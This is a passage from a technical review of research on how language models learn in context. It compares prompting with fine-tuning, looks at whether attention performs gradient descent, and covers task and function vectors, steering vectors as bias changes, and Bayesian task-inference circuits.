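However, part of this similarity may arise simply because attention outputs point in similar directions for most inputs. For a single pair, the gradient of the MLP matrix and the change in the patch are each a column vector times a row vector, so the cosine between them is the cosine between their columns multiplied by the cosine between their rows. The rows are attention outputs, so if those point in similar directions, the cosine between the rows will be high whatever the model has learned. The comparison would be more convincing with controls,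 such as an untrained model or a context with shuffled answers, but Dherin and colleagues report none.

### From regression to text

The regression experiments show that ordinary training can produce a transformer that carries out a learning algorithm as it processes its input. Von Oswald and colleagues call such a transformer a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that contains its own optimisation process. They suspect that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but expect their results for linear attention to explain only a limited part of the process.

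These results may not extend to language models, partly because regression training directly rewards learning from examples in the context. Each problem has a new function, and the example pairs are the only information about it. With text, the examples may only help the model recognise a task it already knows, such as translation. A context about an unfamiliar code or an invented dictionary is closer to the regression problems.

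The training claim also becomes less definite for text. In regression, the inputs, answers and loss are given. For word pairs, we would have to decide which vectors represent the words and which loss the model reduces, and different choices lead to different predictions of the effective weights. Regression results don't show which choices are right, so researchers have to test pretrained language models directly.

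Real tasks are rarely linear in the original inputs, but an MLP can first convert each input into more useful features, and attention can then take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves that differed in height and horizontal shift, with ten known points on each. A trained transformer performed as well as a separate MLP whose output layer took one gradient step on the same points, and the two produced very similar curves.

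In that experiment, only the output layer of the simulated model learned from the context. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes many layers, and computing the gradient for an early layer requires sending the error backward through all the later ones. A linear model has no later layers, so its gradient depends only on the inputs and the errors, which attention can combine in one step. The constructions for regression therefore do not explain how a transformer could reproduce the fine-tuning of its own deep network in a single forward pass.

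## Prompting and fine-tuning compared in language models

Researchers can test the training claim by putting examples in a pretrained language model's prompt, fine-tuning a copy on the same examples, and comparing the two. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made this comparison and concluded that in-context learning is a form of implicit fine-tuning. Later work found flaws in their evidence and identified tasks on which prompting and fine-tuning lead to very different answers.

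### The argument from linear attention

Dai and colleagues begin by dropping the softmax. Each head's output then has one part from the query's own tokens and one from the context's matrix $M_C$:

$$\Big(\sum_{j \in x} v_j k_j^{\top} + \sum_{j \in C} v_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\, q = (M_x + M_C)\, q .$$

Dai and colleagues treat $M_x$ as the initial weights and $M_C$ as an update, following the equivalence described earlier between linear attention and a linear layer trained by gradient descent. The keys correspond to the layer's training inputs and the values to its errors, so they call the values "meta-gradients".

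The two sums have the same form, but a value vector need not be the error of any prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that turn the values into errors, but Dai and colleagues do not show that a language model's values are errors. $M_x$ also differs from query to query, so it is not a weight matrix in the usual sense. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard softmax attention may work in a more complex way.

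For the comparison, the researchers fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, since a context acts on attention by adding keys and values. However, changing these matrices cannot, in general, reproduce a context's effect on a linear-attention layer for every query, as the earlier example with single numbers showed.

### Measuring the similarity

The experiments used two models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and six classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each prompt contained up to 32 labelled examples. A copy of the model then took one gradient step on each of the same examples, in the same order. Dai and colleagues compared the prompted and fine-tuned models in four ways, with these averages over the six tasks:

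| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | none given |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between the attention scores within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the training tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

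The first measure is the percentage of queries the prompted model got right, among those that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. This score tends to be high when prompting works well. On the sentiment task SST2, the smaller model got 29.5% of the queries wrong without examples and 7.3% wrong with them, so prompting corrected at least 75% of the original errors. We would therefore expect a score of at least about 75% even if fine-tuning had corrected errors at random. The actual score was 91.8%. The measure also ignores errors that only prompting corrected. If fine-tuning corrected 10 errors and prompting corrected those 10 and 90 others, the score would be 100%.

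The other measures show weak similarity. A cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, 11 degrees short of a right angle. A rank correlation of 0.193 means that for about 60% of pairs of training tokens, the two methods agree on which token gets more attention, compared with 50% by chance.

The accuracies that Dai and colleagues report rule out an exact match between prompting and fine-tuning. On SST2, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. The prompted and fine-tuned models must therefore have given different answers to at least 164 of the 872 queries. Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design, because the researchers chose the examples that worked best in the prompt and used the same ones for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may also have scored lower because it updated only the attention matrices.

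Dai and colleagues also base an argument on momentum, which often improves gradient descent by adding a fading average of earlier gradients to each step. When they added a similar average of earlier value vectors to attention, a small model's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. This shows that the analogy can suggest useful designs. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, as they point out, and that could help whether or not attention performs gradient descent.

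### Untrained models as a control

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length one before computing the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is $(1, 0, 0)$, the prompt adds $(0, 1.73, 0)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0, 0, 1.73)$. The two changes are at right angles, so their cosine is zero. After scaling, the three outputs are $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$. The changes become $(-0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0, 0.87)$, and their cosine is 0.25, higher than the average Dai and colleagues reported for either model. Without the scaling, the average in the repeated experiment fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

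Deutch and colleagues then ran the same test on a model with random weights. Such a model cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows cannot come from a learning algorithm that it acquired in training. They also tested a version that kept the trained embeddings and normalisation but had random weights elsewhere. For the attention scores, they compared how prompting and fine-tuning changed the scores, instead of comparing the scores themselves. Averaged over the five tasks for which they report these controls, the cosines were:

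| Model | Changes in attention output | Changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, the trained model did no better than the untrained one, so the similarity that Dai and colleagues measured there is not evidence of learned gradient descent. For attention scores, the trained model was clearly ahead on two of the five tasks and slightly behind on two others, so some of that similarity may come from training. The results cover one model and mostly sentiment tasks.

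This control undermines the premise that similar changes are a sign of learning. Deutch and colleagues also question a second premise, that a model reading a prompt has the information needed to compute its own gradient. A layer's gradient depends partly on the layers above it, but when the model reads the examples in a prompt, the layer receives information only from the layers below. A transformer can in principle run the backward calculation of a smaller transformer inside its own layers, but Deutch and colleagues know of no evidence that real models do this.

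Deutch and colleagues tested how much this matters by designing a variant of gradient descent in which no layer uses information from later ones. It converts each layer's output into a next-token prediction, as if that layer were the last, and updates the layer to reduce the prediction's error. Over the six tasks, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores, but both remained low. The variant also produces much larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the size of the updates caused the improvement.

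The objection about later layers concerns how a model could reach its effective weights. The training claim only requires those weights to be close to the trained ones, and a model might reach similar weights in another way. The low similarity scores are therefore more direct evidence against the claim than the missing information is.

### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, use the order of the examples to argue that prompting is not equivalent to gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference, whereas a prompted model's answers depend on it. If the effective weights were equal to the trained weights, changing the order would affect both methods in the same way.

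Deutch and colleagues dispute the premise that the training algorithm uses all the examples at once. They reply that Dai and colleagues trained on one example at a time, which makes the order matter. Suppose a model predicts $wx$, starts with $w = 0$ and learns from the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 4) with a step size of 0.5. A single step on the average error of both pairs gives $w = 1.5$ in either order. If the model trains on one pair at a time, starting with (1, 2) gives $w = 1$ and then $w = 2.5$, while starting with (1, 4) gives $w = 2$ after the first step and leaves it unchanged after the second.

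Shen and colleagues also measured the effect of order. They gave LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, eight news articles labelled by topic, in ten orders. Changing the order changed the output probabilities much more with prompting than with fine-tuning, even fine-tuning on small batches, where order can matter. But they first measured the fine-tuned model after 20 passes through the examples, and the effect of order shrank as training went on. Dai and colleagues made only one pass, so this experiment does not fully address the reply.

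Reordering the examples in a context creates a different context, which may have different effective weights, so effects of order do not count against the all-queries claim.

Shen and colleagues also doubt that results from models trained on regression carry over to language models. Besides the difference in training described earlier, they point out that the attention matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction are almost entirely zeros, unlike those of real models. This point is weaker, because very different weights can implement the same computation. For example, in a transformer without normalisation, rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would make many of the zeros nonzero without changing the output.

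### Different outputs from the same examples

The same study compared prompting and fine-tuning on four classification tasks, with one to eight examples each. This time the researchers fine-tuned all the weights for 200 passes. They compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens under each method. The fine-tuned and prompted models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompted models given the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, where a simulated linear model might plausibly be, left a similar gap.

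Two fine-tuned models also usually had few top tokens in common if they were trained with different learning rates and numbers of passes. The prompted model differed from the fine-tuned models in the study, but another training schedule might produce a model closer to the prompted one.

Accuracy differed too. Fine-tuning on eight examples usually worked worse than prompting with them, probably because the model overfitted. With 512 examples, fine-tuning improved a great deal:

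| Task | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (topic of a news article) | 42% | 69% |
| CB (whether one statement follows from another) | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 (positive or negative sentence) | 49% | 75% |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 36% | 65% |

An answer counted as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, not just the most probable of the labels. According to Shen and colleagues, fine-tuning on 512 examples gave results comparable to prompting with far fewer. They suggest that the prompted model recognises the task and applies what it has already learned. The gap between the two methods changed little across model sizes from 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

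### Wrong labels in the prompt

If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, wrong answers in those examples should lower its accuracy. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using 26 datasets and models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. They put 16 examples in the prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. In most cases accuracy fell by no more than five points, and the average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

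Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from another source usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input, as is usual. The examples apparently helped by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. Min and colleagues also found that using more than eight examples brought little improvement, unlike in ordinary training.

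Random labels are a mild test because about half of them are correct in a task with two possible answers. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, lost nearly ten points in classification but still did better than with no examples.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, went further and reversed every label, marking positive sentences negative and vice versa. A model that follows its examples should then score below 50% on correctly labelled queries. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its answers. Small models mostly kept to the usual meaning of the labels, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

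Large models could also learn arbitrary labels. When Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. Further training on instructions made Google's PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at following reversed ones. Accuracy was scored against the correct labels, so a model that followed the reversed labels would score below guessing. The original PaLM models scored as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained versions did not fall below guessing.

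All these models are several years old, and current models may start to follow reversed labels at a different size. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) repeated the test with other models, including LLaMA and Falcon, averaging 100 runs and using as many examples as fit in the context. When a model could do a task, reversed labels usually made its results significantly worse. The labels therefore matter, even though random labels often worsen results only slightly with 16 examples.

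Neither finding settles the training claim. Researchers often cite the small effect of random labels against it, because training on wrong answers should teach wrong answers. But a short fine-tuning run on the same examples might have a similarly small effect, mainly making the label words more probable and leaving the model's judgement of each sentence largely intact. Following reversed labels looks more like training, but a model could also do this by inferring that the task is to give the opposite answer, a possibility discussed in the next section. A proper test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same wrong labels and compare its answers with the prompted model's, one by one.

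### Facts stated in one direction

The comparison is clearer with facts that a model does not already know. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then gave the models the description and asked for the name. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the fine-tuned model was no more likely to produce the correct name than any random word.

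A simple explanation is that next-token training on a sentence with a name followed by a description rewards the model for producing the description after the name, but not the name after the description. If the sentence is in the prompt instead, attention can match the description in the question to the one in the context and pick up the name beside it.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on this dataset. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the sentences or put all the sentences in its prompt. The model then had to choose the right name from four. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with the sentences in its prompt and near zero after fine-tuning. With neither, it was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

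A score below chance means the fine-tuned model was systematically wrong. For a second group of celebrities, some training sentences gave the description first and the name last. The fine-tuned model learned to put those names after a description, and it tended to choose them whatever the question was.

The failure depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a language model with a different training objective, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%, and that a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping selected parts such as names in their normal order, which also greatly improved performance on reversed facts (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). The gap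 between prompting and fine-tuning on this task therefore reflects one way of training rather than a limit on what the weights can store.

### Rules and resemblance

A model can also generalise differently from the same labelled examples depending on whether it is prompted with them or trained on them. Suppose every spotted mushroom in a set is poisonous and every plain one is edible. A new mushroom is plain but otherwise closely resembles one of the poisonous ones. Someone who applies the rule will call it edible, while someone who goes by overall resemblance will call it poisonous.

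*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on transformers trained on artificial stimuli. The models generalised mostly by rules when the information was in their weights and mostly by resemblance when it was in the context. If in-context learning produced effective weights close to trained ones, one would expect the models to generalise alike in both cases.

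Models pretrained on language, by contrast, followed rules to a significant degree even for information in the context, and larger models did so more. Chan and colleagues suspected that the rule-like structure of language was responsible. They pretrained transformers on artificial data with a similar structure and found that these models also followed rules more often. So how a model generalises from its context depends on its earlier training as well as its architecture, and any algorithm meant to match prompting would have to account for this.

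### The same documents in a prompt and in training

Lampinen and colleagues extended their comparison to other kinds of inference, using invented words so that the model could not already know the answers. In one dataset, the model read statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to decide whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Another dataset contained pairs of premises such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp.

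Prompting did better than fine-tuning in both cases, but by less on the reversed comparisons than with the celebrities. The invented words may be part of the reason, since the prompted model also did considerably worse on the celebrity dataset when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense. Fine-tuning on the premises did better than guessing, perhaps because word associations lead to the right conclusion for some types of inference.

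The largest dataset had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, again with invented words. The categories followed a real hierarchy, in which, for example, a dog is a mammal and therefore warm-blooded. On this dataset, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, possibly because the model could infer the answer from related facts. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it may connect eagles with birds without reversing the first statement.

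Prompting was still better on average, with large gains on reversals and on conclusions that combined several facts. It gained almost nothing when the articles gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else. The contexts contained only about an eighth of these articles, chosen at random, because the model did worse with longer ones. The prompted model may therefore have had less information than the fine-tuned one, although the dataset repeats many of its facts.

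With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, fine-tuning did better than prompting on some of the tests. A preliminary experiment used an invented mathematical procedure that, for instance, turned $b^x$ into $x^b$. Prompting was generally better when there were few examples, but more examples hardly changed its results, while fine-tuning steadily improved. A gap in favour of fine-tuning is also evidence against the equivalence of the two methods.

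The main experiments used a single family of models, and invented words may make both methods behave unusually. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, so researchers can change the rule without inventing facts about imaginary animals.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the training data. A model fine-tuned on the larger set did about as well as the prompted model on the celebrity reversals, and better in many of the other tests.

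### What a difference refutes

Let $T(\theta, C)$ be the weights that result from fine-tuning a model with weights $\theta$ on the context $C$. The comparisons in this section test whether

$$f_{\theta}(C, x) = f_{T(\theta, C)}(x) .$$

If the fine-tuned model and the prompted model clearly differ on some query, the fine-tuned weights are not effective weights for the context in the prompt. Other weights may still reproduce the prompted model's answers.

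The earlier toy model with output $a h_1 + b h_2$ shows how this can happen. Suppose the model, given the context, outputs 7 for the input $(1, 2)$ and 1 for the input $(1, 0)$, but the context contains only the first of these examples. Gradient descent from $a = b = 0$ on that example ends at $a = 1.4$, $b = 2.8$. These weights are right for the first input, but they give 1.4 instead of 1 for the second. The weights $a = 1$, $b = 3$ are right for both, but training on the context alone does not find them.

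The experiments with added conclusions suggest that something similar happens in a language model. Gemini can store the celebrity facts so that it can answer in both directions without the prompt, so weights that can do this exist, at least for the questions tested. The static patches of Mazzawi and colleagues are further evidence that fixed weights can often replace a prompt. Refuting the all-queries claim requires an argument that covers every possible set of weights, such as the earlier arguments about piecewise linear functions and limited storage.

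Plain fine-tuning on the documents is only one possible training algorithm, but the training claim no longer predicts anything if we may adjust the algorithm until its results match the prompted model. Fine-tuning with added conclusions comes close to such an adjustment, because a model first has to read the documents in its prompt to write the conclusions. If this method matches the prompted model, the result supports the all-queries claim, as with context distillation, but does not show that prompting resembles training on the context itself.

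## Descriptions in terms of activations and beliefs

Fine-tuning a model on a context often gives different answers from prompting it with that context, so researchers have looked for other ways to describe what a context does. Some describe its effect as a vector in the model's activations, and others as a belief about which task the text contains. Neither description is in terms of weights, but each can be equivalent to a weight change.

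### One vector in place of the examples

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model should answer "Yellow". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed that the early layers compress the examples into one vector at the last arrow, and that the later layers apply this vector to the query. To test this, they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word such as "Plum", ran the model up to a middle layer and saved the last arrow's activations. The saved vector, which they call a task vector, could not contain anything about corn. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activations at the same layer with the saved vector.

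They tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, using seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. On average, the task vector preserved 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. With neither examples nor a vector, accuracy was only 10–20%. The results varied by task, as these figures for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model show:

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
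|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Lower case to upper case | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| Capital of a country | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Last item of a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if the model does better with it than with the query alone, and nearly as well as with the examples. The vectors for the last three tasks in the table hardly meet that standard. In the first task, the model did better with the vector than with the examples, which is also a mismatch under the all-queries claim.

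A task vector can override the examples in the prompt. When the prompt contained examples of the next-letter task but the researchers inserted the vector for upper case, the model gave the upper-case letter 77% of the time. They also converted the French-to-English vector into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt.

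Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from the outputs of attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then gave the model prompts in which the examples had shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest effect across all tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

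Adding this vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. In the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so these percentages measure how much of the prompted model's success the vector reproduces. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of the given word 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

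### A vector as a change of bias

Researchers call a vector that they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour a steering vector. Suppose we add such a vector $v$ after a layer whose MLP has the final bias $b_2$. With $r$ as the running sum before the MLP, the layer's output becomes

$$r + W_2\,\varphi(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2 + v = r + W_2\,\varphi(W_1 z + b_1) + (b_2 + v).$$

Adding $v$ at every token is therefore the same as changing the bias from $b_2$ to $b_2 + v$. If $v$ comes from the context alone and makes the model answer every query as it would with the context, the all-queries claim is true for that context. In GPT-J, the change in bias affects only 4,096 of the model's six billion weights.

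The token patch contains the same kind of bias change, but with a different vector for each query. The best single replacement for these vectors is their average. Mazzawi and colleagues point out that this justifies a common way to build steering vectors, which is to average the differences between activations under contrasting prompts. The average works well only if the differences are similar. If one query needs a shift of $(1, 0)$ and another needs $(-1, 0)$, the average is zero and helps neither.

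The experiments with task and function vectors differ from a bias change because Todd and colleagues add their vector only at the last token, whereas a bias acts at every token. With the query "Corn →", a bias would also change the activations for "Corn", which later layers use. But if we add the vector before the first layer, and every query ends with an arrow that occurs nowhere else, changing the arrow's entry in the embedding table has exactly the same effect.

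Hendel and colleagues replace the arrow's activations instead of adding to them. If the activations are $(1, 2)$ for one query and $(3, 0)$ for another, replacing both with $(5, 5)$ means adding $(4, 3)$ to the first and $(2, 5)$ to the second. No single bias at that layer can do both, although a more complicated weight change might.

One can also train the vector directly. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, froze all of a model's weights and used gradient descent to find the added vector that made correct answers most probable. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors in early layers did at least as well as eight examples, on average over seven tasks. On the sentiment task SST-2, a trained vector reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for a rank-one LoRA change with twice as many trainable numbers and 85.7% for a prefix with the same number.

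Training such a vector is fine-tuning with very few parameters. Its success shows that a small change is enough for these tasks, but the trained vector may not resemble anything the model computes from examples. Vectors taken from a prompted run are therefore better evidence for the claim about mechanism.

The two kinds of vector also differ in late layers, where function vectors lose most of their effect. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector works by triggering nonlinear computations in the layers after it. But Yang and colleagues found that trained vectors still have a useful effect in late layers, and that the layers after the vector mostly rotate and stretch it, which is a linear operation. The weak effect of function vectors in late layers may therefore come partly from how researchers extract them.

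### Where one vector falls short

According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), research on these vectors has mainly used one-token answers and tasks that are easy to infer from the examples. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tried a slightly harder kind of task, in which the model must apply a rule in both directions. A prompt such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" requires the answer "d". They compared task vectors with ten examples in LLaMA 7B:

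| Rule | Vector, forwards only | Vector, backwards only | Vector, both directions | Examples, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → A | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| go → going | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| hello → bonjour | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |

In the letter task, the vector often led to the right letter but the wrong case.

Dong and colleagues explain the failure by supposing that a task vector acts like a single example, a weighted mixture of the real ones. In linear attention, learning from one example by gradient descent gives a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector $u$. If the matrix turns $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$, both must be multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ but must also return $x$, so $c$ is 1 or $-1$. The matrix can therefore swap two vectors only if they are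 equal or differ only in sign.

They compare these exceptions to copying a letter and giving an antonym. On these tasks, which also work in both directions, the vector did nearly as well as the examples, scoring 98% against 100% for copying and 73% against 83% for antonyms.

The proof covers linear attention, but a language model's later layers are nonlinear, so a single vector could in principle encode the instruction "swap the case" and trigger whatever computation the model uses to follow it. The experiment tested only vectors extracted from prompts, so it shows a weakness of these vectors but does not rule out that some other bias change could do the task.

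Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, left the examples in the prompt and replaced some activations with activations from another task. In a Llama model with three billion weights, replacing the activations of one token, either the last token of the examples or the first token of the query, never made the model switch tasks. Replacing the activations of all the answers in the examples sometimes did. This worked best when the examples showed a word repeated twice and the inserted activations came from prompts about upper case. The model then gave the upper-case word 94% of the time, but the average over all 56 pairs of tasks was 16.7%.

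These results are compatible with those of Hendel and colleagues, because Cheng and Zhang did not replace the activations of the prompt's last token. If they replaced only one example's activations, the other four still showed the original task. Their results suggest that information about the task is spread over the answers in the examples before it reaches the last token. The heads that Todd and colleagues selected are consistent with this, since they attend mainly to those answers.

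Some of that information concerns the format of the output. Activations from the upper-case task had no effect on prompts that asked for upper case followed by a full stop, although both tasks used the same operation. The study used small models and simple tasks, so it is unclear how widely this result applies.

### A belief about the task

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe the effect of a context as a change of belief. The sentences of a document usually share a topic, a format and a purpose. A model that predicts the next word well must infer these hidden features from the text so far. Examples in a prompt also share a hidden feature, namely the task, and the model can infer it in the same way. If $t$ stands for a task, the prediction is

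$$p(y \mid C, x) = \sum_t p(t \mid C, x)\; p(y \mid x, t).$$

Training determines what the model would answer under each task. The context changes only the probabilities of the tasks.

Suppose a model can do two tasks, labelling the sentiment of a sentence correctly and labelling it the wrong way round. Its initial belief is 95% for the ordinary task and 5% for the reversed one, and it assigns a 10% chance to a mistaken label under either task. An example with a reversed label is nine times as likely under the reversed task (0.9 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds of that task by nine, from 5:95 to 45:95, which is a probability of 32%.

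| Reversed examples | Belief in the reversed task | Logarithm of the odds | Probability of "negative" for a positive sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | −2.94 | 14% |
| 1 | 32% | −0.75 | 36% |
| 2 | 81% | 1.45 | 75% |
| 3 | 97% | 3.65 | 88% |

A model can therefore follow reversed labels without learning anything new about sentiment. The same account could explain why random labels often do little harm. With four correct and four reversed labels, the factors of nine cancel, and the belief stays at 5%.

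This explanation depends on which tasks we include. Suppose we add a third task, in which a coin toss decides each label, and start with a belief of 1% in it and 94% in the ordinary task. After 16 examples, half of them with wrong labels, the belief in the coin toss is about 97%. The correct label for a new sentence then has a probability of only 51%, but it is still the more probable label, so accuracy does not fall. Accuracy is therefore the same whether the belief stays unchanged or shifts almost entirely to the coin toss. For a language model trained on a large part of the internet, nobody knows the full list of tasks or their starting probabilities, so the belief description is hard to refute.

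The belief description is also closely related to the weight description. In the table, each reversed example adds 2.20 to the log odds. If the model stores the starting value of $-2.94$ as a bias, changing this bias to 3.65 has the same effect as three reversed examples, whatever the query. Any evidence about the task in the query also adds to the bias. In this model, a change of belief is exactly an all-queries weight change, and it varies continuously with the evidence.

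The two descriptions also agree for regression. Suppose the hidden weight has a normal distribution around zero, with the same variance as the noise in the answers. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), its expected value is $10/(5 + 1) \approx 1.67$, which is the ridge solution from the earlier example. Akyürek and colleagues' transformers that matched ridge regression therefore behaved both like Bayesian learners and like models with temporarily changed weights.

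### Copying from the text or recognising its source

To test whether a model behaves like a Bayesian learner, researchers have to know the tasks and their starting probabilities, so they train small models on artificial data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for what follows each state.

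A model can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can count what has followed the present state so far, or it can work out which of the training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's transition table. Both are Bayesian predictions with different starting beliefs. Counting assumes that the chain was drawn afresh from all possible chains, while the second method assumes that it is one of the chains seen in training.

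For example, suppose B follows A with probability 0.9 in one training chain and 0.1 in another. In a new sequence, B has followed A six times out of ten. Recognition makes the first chain 81 times as likely as the second and predicts B with a probability of 0.89. Counting, with a uniform starting belief about the probability, gives 7/12, or about 0.58.

Gibson and colleagues compared the model's outputs with both kinds of prediction. The model ended up close to the ideal recogniser when there were few training chains, and close to the ideal counter when there were very many. They then traced the circuits (the attention heads and MLPs) that carry out each computation.

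The counting circuit is an induction head. At each position, the first attention layer records the previous state. The second layer attends to positions where the recorded state matches the current one and reads the states there. If a prompt contains "sea mer" and later ends in "sea", an induction head attends to the earlier "mer" and makes "mer" more probable as the next word. Olsson and colleagues identified such heads in large language models in 2022 and proposed them as a likely main mechanism of in-context learning.

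The recognition circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, doesn't look for matches. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The last MLP, $\psi$, combines the average with the present state $s_n$ to give the prediction $\hat\pi$:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi = \psi(s_n, \phi).$$

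The average $\phi$ is a task vector. Replacing it with the average from another chain's sequence made the model predict according to that chain. Linear decoders could read the probability of each training chain from $\phi$, but were less successful with the counts. In this model, the belief is an activation vector, so the belief description and the activation description refer to the same thing.

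It also acts as a change of bias. In a simplified version of the circuit, the last MLP receives the present state and $\phi$ side by side, so its first step is

$$W_s s_n + W_\phi \phi + b = W_s s_n + (b + W_\phi \phi).$$

The vector $W_\phi\phi$ depends only on the context, apart from the query's small share of the average. An induction head has no such fixed vector, because what it retrieves depends on the current state. But with ten states, we could store everything it might retrieve in a table of 100 numbers and use that table as a weight matrix. The weight description therefore fits both circuits, and we cannot use it to tell which one a model uses.

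Which circuit the model used depended on the number of training chains and the length of training. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model learned to recognise them and never formed an induction head. With more, it formed an induction head first, but longer training replaced this with recognition if there were up to an estimated 7,000 chains. Near the boundary of 94, some training runs formed an induction head and others did not, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the boundary, so the outcome depends partly on which circuit develops faster.

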